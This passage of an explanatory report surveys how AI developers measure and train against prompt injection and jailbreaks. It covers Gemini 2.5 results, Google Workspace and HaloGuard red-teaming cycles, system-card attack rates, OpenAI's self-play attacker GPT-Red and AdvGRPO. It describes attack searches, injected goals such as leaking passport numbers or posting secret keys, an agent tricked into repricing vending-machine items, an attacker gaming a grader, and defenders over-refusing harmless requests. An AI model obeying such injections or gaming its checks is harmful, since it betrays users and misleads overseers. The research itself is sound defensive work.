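| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | −46.2 |
| | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | −25.4 |
| | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | −70.6 |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | −5.4 |
| | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | −37.2 |
| | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% | −98.6 |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%. The six attack success rates average 89.4% on Gemini 2.0 and 42.1% on Gemini 2.5, so the 47% figure is a difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is 53%.

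Neither number applies to an attacker who can choose a search method. Beam search accounts for about 60% of the total reduction, and an attacker would stop using it. If only the best search for each tool counts, the average ASR falls from 99.9% to 74.1%, or 26 points. On the calendar tool, the best search is TAP, whose ASR fell by just 5 points.

TAP doesn't seem to have needed more effort on Gemini 2.5 either. It took 4,320 queries to find its best calendar text on Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 on Gemini 2.5. Each count includes only the queries up to the run's best text, so the counts don't measure how many queries TAP needs to reach the same success rate on both models.

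TAP's results suggest that the training worked on the email tool but hardly carried over to the calendar, while the other two searches lost more effectiveness on the calendar than on email. With only one tool in each group, it is hard to say how well the protection carries over to new tools in general. Beam search's zero also doesn't prove that no text works, because training may have only hidden the signal that this search follows.

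Before running the new searches, the team inserted attack texts that had worked on Gemini 2.0 into 1,799 prompts, which covered all three kinds of private data and five tools not used in the training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. From this test alone, a developer would have reported that the training prevented four-fifths of attacks on unfamiliar tools. The team says that it would have drawn the wrong conclusion if it had run no other tests.

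Some of the gap between the 18% and the 94.6% exists because they are different statistics. The replay figure is an average over many saved texts, most of them far from the best possible attack on the new model. The TAP figure is for the single most effective text, which is the one an attacker would send.

The comparison also can't show how much of the change came from training on attacks, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. The team thinks Gemini 2.5's greater capability made attacks in ordinary language more effective, which offset part of the gain. Testing that would require a copy of Gemini 2.5 without the security training. The team also used the same attacks (TAP, beam search and actor-critic) to produce the training examples and to test the model. It accepts that it doesn't know whether the training protects against other kinds of search.

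Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the report, calls Gemini 2.5 the company's "most secure model family to date". That is consistent with the table, where every ASR fell, but the model can still reveal a passport number in 19 out of 20 conversations when the attacker uses the right text.

The team found no noticeable loss of general ability. As evidence, it cites a score of 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. This score was level with those of other top models at the time. It is a reasonable check for broad damage, but it gives little evidence of whether an agent has become too suspicious of ordinary emails. Benign utility on agent tasks would measure that.

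### Adding a warning to the trained model

The warning that helped produce the training data can also be used as a defence by itself. The team tested it on the calendar scenario with TAP, the strongest search.

| | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 (trained on attacks) | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The combination did best, and the team uses this result to argue for several layers of defence, but most of the improvement came from the warning. Adding it to Gemini 2.5 lowered the ASR by 88 points, while changing from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 lowered it by about 5 points with or without the warning. Gemini 2.5 had trained on responses that an earlier model wrote under this same warning, yet without the warning it behaved very differently on the unfamiliar tool from a model given the warning.

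Google doesn't rely on the warning sentence, although adding it to a prompt takes much less computation than a round of training. One problem is that the sentence forbids exposing private data, which some users want to do, for example when they ask an assistant to send their passport number to a travel agent. The test also included only attacks that steal data through one extra function call. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning fits this simple case too closely and would do worse against attacks with several steps. The warning also doesn't cover attacks with other goals, such as deleting a calendar event.

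### Google Workspace's continuous programme

A product needs a wider testing cycle than a model alone, because the developer can also change the product's filters and permissions. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office software.

Google collects new attacks from its own human testers, automated red-teaming, outside researchers rewarded for reporting weaknesses, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team. A tool called Simula then generates variants, which Google divides into training and validation sets.

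Some defences can be updated faster than others. Rules that require a user's confirmation, clean up web links or restrict which tools can follow each other need only a new configuration. Google can also use this configuration system to block a specific text by pattern matching. Gavish calls this a "point fix" and presents it as faster than retraining a model. Filters based on machine learning need retraining on the new variants, and filters based on language models get revised instructions. Google also uses the same data to train Gemini itself.

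Google measures a defence by simulating attacks on several Workspace apps with the defence on and then off. This is a sound way to find out what one change contributes, because everything else stays the same. It is less suited to tracking progress over the years, because Google keeps updating the attack data. Scores from different months come from different tests unless somebody reruns the older system on the new data.

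The attacks in the validation set are new to the filter, but they come from the same generator and catalogue as the training attacks. A good score therefore shows that the filter recognises variants of known attacks. Only the human testers and the adaptive searches can show whether it stops uncatalogued kinds of attack.

Outsiders can't judge how well the programme works, because Gavish gives no attack success rates. The only improvement Gavish quantifies is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which measures how much test material Google produces rather than how well its defences resist attacks.

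### HaloGuard's seven-day cycle

HaloGuard, a pair of small open-weight filters from Astroware AI, goes through the cycle every week. HaloGuard 1.0 screens the user's request, and HaloGuard 2.0 reads the model's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through. According to Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) in *HaloGuard 2.0*, anyone in an open pool of testers can attack a tool-using agent with both filters switched on for four days. The team spends the next three days selecting successful attacks and retraining the filters on them.

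A successful attack has passed both the request filter and the reply filter, so the team has to decide which one to correct. If the request was recognisably harmful, the attack becomes training data for the request filter. If the request looked acceptable but the reply turned harmful, the attack is used to train the reply filter. In that case, a curator marks where the harm begins and adds a safe reply to the same request. The filter then has to learn the difference between the two replies, because rejecting the request would also reject the safe reply.

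The team introduced such pairs after discovering that an earlier version of the reply filter made little use of the replies themselves. In the original training data, 98% of harmful replies were harmful from the first word, so the request alone was usually enough to classify a reply correctly. The team built a test of 332 requests, each with one safe reply and one that turned harmful partway through. The filter correctly stopped just the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, stopped both in 45.8%, and stopped neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe reply, an error it would presumably have made a few times if it had been using the replies.

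The team finalised this test set before generating the corrective training data, which is good practice for comparing versions. Lenin and colleagues point out that the same software produced the test set and the training data, so the test still favours a filter trained on the new data.

The team was less strict about separating training from testing for the version that covers 17 languages. After corrective training, its F1 score on a public benchmark rose from 64.9 to 83.1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful replies caught. But the team generated the corrective data from seeds gathered from failures on that benchmark, so although the filter didn't train on the benchmark's own examples, it trained on material aimed at its weak points there. Some of the 18-point gain may therefore be specific to that benchmark, and a benchmark that played no part in the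 training would give a better estimate.

The team scores the weekly attacks using several language models as judges of harmful content. For attacks on the agent, it plants secrets in the agent's files and checks whether the agent reveals the exact text, so success is unambiguous. It also removes near-duplicate attacks so that one idea submitted many times doesn't dominate the training data.

Lenin and colleagues don't report scores for each cycle, so it is unclear how much a week of attacks and retraining improves the filters. Raw counts of successful attacks wouldn't show this reliably, because they also depend on how many people take part, how skilled they are and how much time they have that week. Running a fixed search procedure on every version, alongside the contest, would give a more consistent comparison.

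### What developers publish with each release

Developers often publish a system card when they release a model, describing its tests and risks. Anthropic's cards include prompt injection results in several settings. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates these results by type of task, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on.

In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 succeeded. When the model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 17.8% chance of success, twenty attempts would have broken 98% of the scenarios. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than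 others, and nobody could have calculated the 78.6% from the single-attempt rate alone.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page of notes on the card for a later model, Mythos Preview, gives results for three models side by side. Its computer-use rates are for a single attempt.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, extended thinking | 17.8% | 12.0% | 0.43% |
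| Computer use, standard thinking | 20.0% | 14.4% | 0.39% |
| Browser, no safeguards | 80.41% | 55.41% | 0.68% |
| Browser, with safeguards | 7.43% | 4.05% | 0.00% |

Including older models in this kind of table helps show whether an improvement comes from a better model or an easier test. The 17.8% for Opus 4.6 matches the figure from February, which suggests that Anthropic did not change the computer-use test. The drop to below 1% is too large to be chance. In the browser results, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are 7 points apart with safeguards and 80 points apart without them, so the safeguards conceal most of the difference between the models.

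Comparing results from different cards is harder. In February, coding attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the June card that adaptive coding attacks, again with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 2.09% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.41% of the time on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Either Opus became easier to attack between the two versions or the test became harder. Running the June test on Opus 4.6 would show which.

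Some of the tests themselves have changed. Anthropic says in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it assessed resistance to injection partly with a new benchmark. According to *Gray Swan*, another page of notes, about the security company that runs several of Anthropic's tests, the two companies found and corrected grading errors in a benchmark of 19 scenarios, and the published results use the corrected grading. Results from before the correction no longer belong in the same series as later ones.

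Newer models are close to the bottom of these scales. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites the card as showing that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. The earlier browser test of Mythos Preview, in which one attack succeeded, had 148 scenarios, so the test set has probably changed along with the model.

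On a Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so the 0.2-point gap between them is probably mostly noise. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 looks real, but Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 may not be. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so these results don't cover its newest model.

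OpenAI expresses its results as robustness, the share of cases in which the model resists. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on direct injections and 97.13% on indirect ones in October 2026. The model therefore failed to resist about one in 35 indirect injections, compared with one in 10,000 direct ones.

GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate isn't comparable to Opus 5's 2.0%, because the two companies used different tests and the figure for Opus 5 allows 15 attempts. GPT-6 Sol's score also can't show a trend without an earlier OpenAI model's score on the same test.

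Existing tests may have become too easy for Google's newer models. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on long office tasks, is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in that conclusion, so its claim is weak evidence. If it is true, researchers can no longer use the other benchmarks to measure whether Google's next model is more robust.

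Anthropic's results can be compared between models in the same table, but only sometimes between system cards. Results for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 can be compared because Google repeated the same attack searches on the same two scenarios. A single percentage in an announcement can't be compared with other results until the developer says what the attacker could do.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires some of this testing from providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model falls into this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.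 The technical documentation must describe in detail any internal or external adversarial testing.

The Act doesn't specify a maximum attack success rate, an attack method or a number of attempts. Its preamble calls for evaluation particularly before a model first goes on the market and for continuous assessment of systemic risks over the model's lifetime, but Article 55 doesn't require a new search for attacks on every version. The reference to the state of the art may matter more in practice. Given the results on adaptive attacks, a provider that only replayed a fixed set of old attacks would struggle to argue that its tests met that standard.

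The duty is also narrower than the testing that Google and Anthropic describe. A systemic risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale. An injection that steals one person's passport number would not normally qualify, but a single text that works on millions of inboxes might.

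## Training an attacker and a defender together

Google's team attacked Gemini 2.0, trained the next version on the attacks that worked, and then attacked that version. In a cycle like this, the training examples always come from attacks on an older model. A developer can also search for attacks during training, generating new ones against the current model each time it changes.

### The min-max formula

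The usual formula for this kind of adversarial training is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\,\in\,C(x)} L\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde{x}),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The model *f* has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Each example in the training data *D* pairs an ordinary input *x* with the developer's desired output *y*, and 𝔼 averages over these examples. *C(x)* is again the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows. The loss *L* grows as the model's output gets further from *y*.

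The inner maximization finds the allowed input that does the most damage under the current parameters. The outer minimization then searches for parameters that keep this worst-case damage small.

Researchers developed the method on image classifiers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) as early work. For a classifier, *x* is a photo, *y* is its label and *C(x)* is the set of all images within a few brightness levels of the original. A developer can use gradients to find a damaging image in a few steps, which makes it practical to generate new ones throughout training.

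For an email assistant, *x* is a conversation in which the model fetches some emails, *y* is an honest summary, and *C(x)* contains every version of that conversation, with any text in the attacker's email. The developer has to replace the maximum with a search, which may find a bad input but rarely the worst one. Training therefore reduces an underestimate of the true loss, and if the search is weak, the model learns to resist only the weak attacks it finds.

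Training on a fixed list of attacks replaces *C(x)* with the list, which stays the same when θ changes. Once the model handles every attack on the list, the loss is close to zero and the model learns little more from it, even if a slightly different attack would still succeed. A search inside the training loop would look for such an attack and add it to the training.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a simple version of the loop on text classifiers, such as one that separates spam from ordinary email. In each round they attacked the current model with GCG, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate (ASR) from above 90% to below 20%. The pool keeps old attacks because training only on the newest ones could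 make the model lose its resistance to the rest. The clean examples help preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs, which usually held steady or improved.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GCG does not improve from one search to the next. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a language model that gets better at attacking as it trains. OpenAI trained it through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker and its defenders train at the same time, so progress on one side makes the task harder for the other. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues say this makes it the largest published training run of its kind for safety.

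In the case of an indirect prompt injection, one round goes like this:

1. The training software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender model to carry it out. Most tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training for agents, such as reading email, browsing or writing code.
2. It picks an insertion point and a goal for the attacker. The insertion point might be the body of one email, and the goal might be to post a secret key to an outside address. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original email.
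3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and revises them. When it is satisfied, or out of time, it submits one final attack. The software discards the practice runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The software puts the attack into the email, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
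7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In the third step, the attacker sees the defender's whole run, often with output probabilities and comments from judge models. This is much more feedback than an outsider gets when emailing a stranger's assistant. The attacker can also write code that tests many variants at once. Wallace and colleagues measured how much such practice helps, using an attacker whose weights stayed fixed. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often by revising one line of attack than by making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

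The validity check keeps the attacker within its threat model. Someone who controls a web page can change its text but not how the defender's search tool works. An attacker in training would tamper with the tool if the software allowed it. The check may also require the attack to match the format of the tool's output or stay under a certain length.

Some invalid wins are harder to catch. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker was rewarded for exploiting a flaw in the program. A defender trained on many such cases would learn to satisfy the program rather than to follow its instructions. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use such tricks.

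A defender that halts at an injection stops the attacker but doesn't earn its own reward. The attacker's and defender's rewards therefore aren't simply opposites, and the defender has a reason to ignore the injection and carry on with its task.

The jailbreak version is closer to a contest over a single score. A judge model rates how close the defender's answer is to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The software rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only require the defender to translate or reformat it, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

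### Why the attacker faces several defenders

In early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of strategies. A defender trained against it would learn to resist those strategies and little else. Wallace and colleagues therefore added more defenders, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack. No single strategy works on all of them, so the attacker gets more reward by first finding the weaknesses of the defender it faces.

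To check this, the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights. They then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many didn't work, which suggests that the attacker had adjusted to each defender.

It also helps if the defenders keep learning. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at breaking the defender it trained against but did worse against others. In self-play, they saved copies of both sides at several points in training and played them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved defender, including old ones, so they had not forgotten how to exploit weaknesses that the current defender no longer had.

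### The controlled comparison of attackers

Wallace and colleagues trained three copies of a smaller GPT-5-series model to test whether an attacker that learns produces a better defender. The first copy trained against a frozen attacker, a language model with fixed weights that wrote attacks from instructions. The second copy's frozen attacker could also query the defender and revise its drafts. The third copy trained against an attacker that learned through self-play.

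The scenarios were direct prompt injections. The researchers measured each defender on held-out tests of the same general kind. Self-play gave the fastest improvement and the best final robustness.

This comparison is the best evidence for self-play itself, because the three defenders differ mainly in the attacker they faced. It covers only one small defender model and only direct injections. Self-play also uses extra computation to train the attacker, which may account for some of its advantage.

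Another experiment tested how training had changed GPT-Red as an attacker. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent in ten new data-theft scenarios, three times each. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, its additional training is the likely reason.

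GPT-Red also worked outside simulations. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### What changed in GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models: the flagship, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), explains that GPT-Red finished training first and then produced injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's self-play. Wallace and colleagues describe a set of these attacks, sorted by how often they worked on a defender model. This approach sounds closer to the Gemini team's method, with a much stronger attacker, than to a search that restarts every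 time the model changes.

In the most demanding test, GPT-Red had query access to each model from GPT-5.3 onwards and attacked it in scenarios from a late-2025 public red-teaming contest. Its attack success rate fell with each new version and was below 4% on GPT-5.6. OpenAI ran this test without the product's outer safeguards, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in an August update to the results, indirect attacks succeeded at average rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates are per attempt, so if every attempt had the same independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

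Resistance improved most against fake reasoning, in which an attack imitates the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues also tested this style, and an early version of GPT-Red discovered it independently. The share of these attacks resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The attacks came from a training run that specialised in this style, so the result measures how well OpenAI fixed a weakness it already knew about.

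Wallace and colleagues also kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training:

- the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half
- one dataset from each area, such as web search and function calling
- the whole area of agentic coding, in which the model works with files and software tools

Depending on the set, between 11% and nearly half of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6, although some of those successes may be grading errors. These rates aren't comparable with the 4% in the contest scenarios. One of these sets contains only attacks that had already worked unusually well on another model, while the 4% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including many poor ones.

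The choice of attacks matters just as much for direct injections. OpenAI reports that Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Sol's 95.9% score on fake reasoning, also a direct attack, means it failed on 4.1%, a rate about 80 times as high.

A simpler test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replays known injections on several versions. The table gives the share that each model resisted.

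| Model | Injections in connected apps, such as email | Stronger injections in search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The test on connected apps stopped being informative around GPT-5.4. Scores on search and function calls still improve with each version tested, but these two tests use a fixed set of known attacks, so the gains may not carry over to new ones.

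None of these comparisons between versions isolates the effect of GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in scale of training, general ability and many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The versions in between aren't clean baselines either, because OpenAI trained them on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. That training began with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, and with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

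GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, before GPT-5.6 existed. Part of the drop in attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-5.6 could therefore come from GPT-Red attacking a model it hadn't trained against.

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, and Sol resists them about as well as GPT-5.5 does, according to the system card. If general ability alone had made GPT-5.6 harder to manipulate, its resistance to jailbreaks would probably have improved somewhat too. The lack of improvement makes it more plausible that the training on injections caused the gains on injections, though the jailbreak test is noisy and OpenAI calls its results directional.

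OpenAI also says that ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that the model doesn't refuse legitimate requests by default. Its announcement gives no figures for either claim, such as benign utility with and without the additional training.

### When one attacker trains and tests the model

GPT-Red produced the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on and then carried out much of the testing. If GPT-Red never generates a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 won't train on it, and GPT-Red's tests won't include it. ASR would fall whether GPT-5.6 had become robust to attacks in general or only to GPT-Red's. New scenarios don't remove this problem, because GPT-Red writes the texts for them too.

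OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks from other sources. The model scored better on TensorTrust, a collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game, and it resisted every human-written attack from the contest when OpenAI replayed them. Both sets are fixed, so the attacks couldn't adapt to GPT-5.6. A better test would use an adaptive attacker from a different source, such as a genetic search or another company's model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the company's tests with the same attacker.

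Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks that unfold over several turns, and jailbreaks for forbidden content. The results for text injections are weak evidence about these areas. An attacker may use several messages to make a request seem normal, and a defender trained mostly against single-message attacks may not have learned to notice.

### AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) studied the same idea on a smaller scale, mostly for jailbreaks, in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses small open models, so they could remove one component at a time and rerun the training.

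The attacker and the defender are separate models that take turns. For ten steps the attacker learns while the defender's weights stay fixed, and for the next ten the defender learns while the attacker's stay fixed. The defender's objective is

$$\max_{\theta_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_{\text{adv}}}\big[1-A(y,o)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_{\text{benign}}}\big[H(y,o)\big]$$

Here *o* is a request, *y* is the defender's reply, *A* is a judge's score for how far the reply satisfies a harmful request, and *H* is a score for how helpful the reply is to a harmless one. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The left-hand term rewards resistance to the attacker, and the right-hand term rewards help with ordinary requests, so a defender that refuses everything loses the reward for helpfulness.

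The attacker is rewarded for raising *A*. It also receives a score for writing prompts that stay on the subject, follow the assigned strategy and make sense. Without this score, an attacker whose attempts all failed would have nothing to learn from.

The learning method, called GRPO, makes several attempts at each request and compares them with one another:

$$\text{advantage}_g=\frac{r_g-\mu}{\sigma}$$

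where *r<sub>g</sub>* is the reward for attempt *g*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Four attempts with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.7 and each failure gets −0.6, so training makes the successful kind more likely. If all four rewards are equal, the method sets every advantage to zero and nobody learns anything from the group.

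This is why an evenly matched attacker matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because turning away a clumsy attack is easier than inventing a good one. The defender's rewards are then nearly all the same, so the team first trained the attacker alone. Starting with an "uncensored" model, one whose tendency to refuse had been removed, was not enough. Against GPT-4.1, the best uncensored model succeeded on 55% of the requests in one benchmark, while a trained attacker of the same size reached 91% over several turns.

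All the defenders in the next table started as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame are earlier methods for training both sides. The first three columns of results give ASRs, where lower is better, and the last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless answered, XSTest |
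|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame gave the lowest ASRs, but its defender refused about a fifth of the harmless requests in XSTest. AdvGRPO's defender refused far fewer of them. The defender trained against the larger attacker was safer than the one trained against the smaller attacker, but it also refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless requests (11%, compared with 4%). A stronger attacker seems to have made the defender somewhat more likely to refuse requests in general.

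In the experiments that removed one component, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1% without the attacker's head start. This suggests that the head start matters, but less firmly than the averages imply, because each average covers three training runs and the runs without the head start had a standard deviation of 17 points.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against a single defender, and their attacker also narrowed to a few strategies. They suspect this is why the defender remained fairly weak against DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in an unfamiliar style. All the safety figures in the table come from fixed collections of prompts, so they don't measure how the trained defender would do against a new attacker that adapts to it, which is the threat that training both sides is meant to address.

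### Whether defenders gain ground as both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure this balance in language models, in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The study covers classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and includes one test of harmful requests. Its models are now old and small. Most of the attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of a text.

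Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. In the Pythia family of models, GCG's success rate on film reviews fell from almost 100% at the smallest size to under 20% at 12 billion parameters, but on spam, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than the one with 124 million. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly concluded in 2026 that larger models take more resources to jailbreak but don't necessarily become more robust to the same degree. Giving the attacker more computation, by contrast, raised its success rate smoothly at every model size Howe's team tried.

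In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more compute. They also resisted slightly altered attacks better. After training on attack strings placed at the end of a text, large models kept most of their resistance when the string appeared nine-tenths of the way through, while small models improved slowly or not at all. No model resisted the string well when it came at the beginning.

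The team then asked how much the attacker must spend to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on training. The results for each model fall roughly on a line when both axes are logarithmic, which means

$$C_{\text{attack}}=k\,(C_{\text{defence}})^{s}$$

The constant *k* sets how many resources it takes to attack the model to begin with, and *s* is the slope of the line. At a slope of 1, the success rate would stay the same if both sides doubled their resources. All the measured slopes were below 1. At a slope of 0.5, for instance, if the defender used 100 times as many resources, the attacker would need only 10 times as many to keep the same success rate.

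At any fixed model size, then, the attacker gained on the defender. But *k* rose with model size, and Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continued, large enough models would take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates from one method of attack and one of defence. The team notes that finding training attacks with less compute might improve the slope, while an unfamiliar kind of attack made it worse.

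The slope also doesn't account for who spends the compute and how often. A developer trains a model once and protects all its users. The attacker in this study ran a new search for every text, but the sender of a malicious email can reuse the text from one search on every inbox where it works. Training that only stops such reusable texts could therefore be very useful, even if a determined attacker could still break any single conversation.

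Developers can now use far more computing power than most attackers. Besides training GPT-Red, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 data-centre graphics processor to search for jailbreaks that work on many requests. Few criminals could match that, so a slope below 1 needn't mean that the typical attacker is winning. But a government might match it, and a clever person sometimes finds in an afternoon a jailbreak that a large search missed.

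GPT-Red's success rate fell from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, which is encouraging, but the attacker stayed the same while the defenders improved. Earlier models had trained against GPT-Red's predecessors, and GPT-Red still broke them. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which would then help train the next model. Whether defenders gain an advantage depends on how well a successor to GPT-Red performs after training against GPT-5.6.

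OpenAI has since tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, with its newest internal attackers, and describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. To measure the balance between attacker and defender, OpenAI would have to run those attackers on both models and publish the success rates, along with the resources used to train each side.

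## Which discovered attacks make useful training data

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that its searches had found, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. Security teams call this purple-teaming because it combines the work of red teams, which attack, and blue teams, which defend. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two red-teamers and found that the one with the higher attack success rate (ASR) usually gave its defender worse training data. Their method, PIPETTE, therefore rewards a red-teamer for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding.

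### RL-Hammer and PISmith

Both red-teamers are language models that learn to write injections through GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same goal. A well-defended target blocks nearly every early attempt, so the red-teamers have few successes to learn from.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, avoided this problem by attacking an easy model and a robust one at the same time. An injection that worked on only one of them earned part of the reward, so their attacker, RL-Hammer, could learn from the easy model before anything worked on the robust one. They also removed the usual penalty for the attacker drifting from its original model. In tests with a single tool call, RL-Hammer reached an attack success rate of 98% on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5.

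Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, attack only the defended model. PISmith gets a bonus for less predictable wording when its outputs become too uniform, and it learns more from a success when successes are rare. The weight on a success is

$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\qquad\text{for } \bar r<\tau$$

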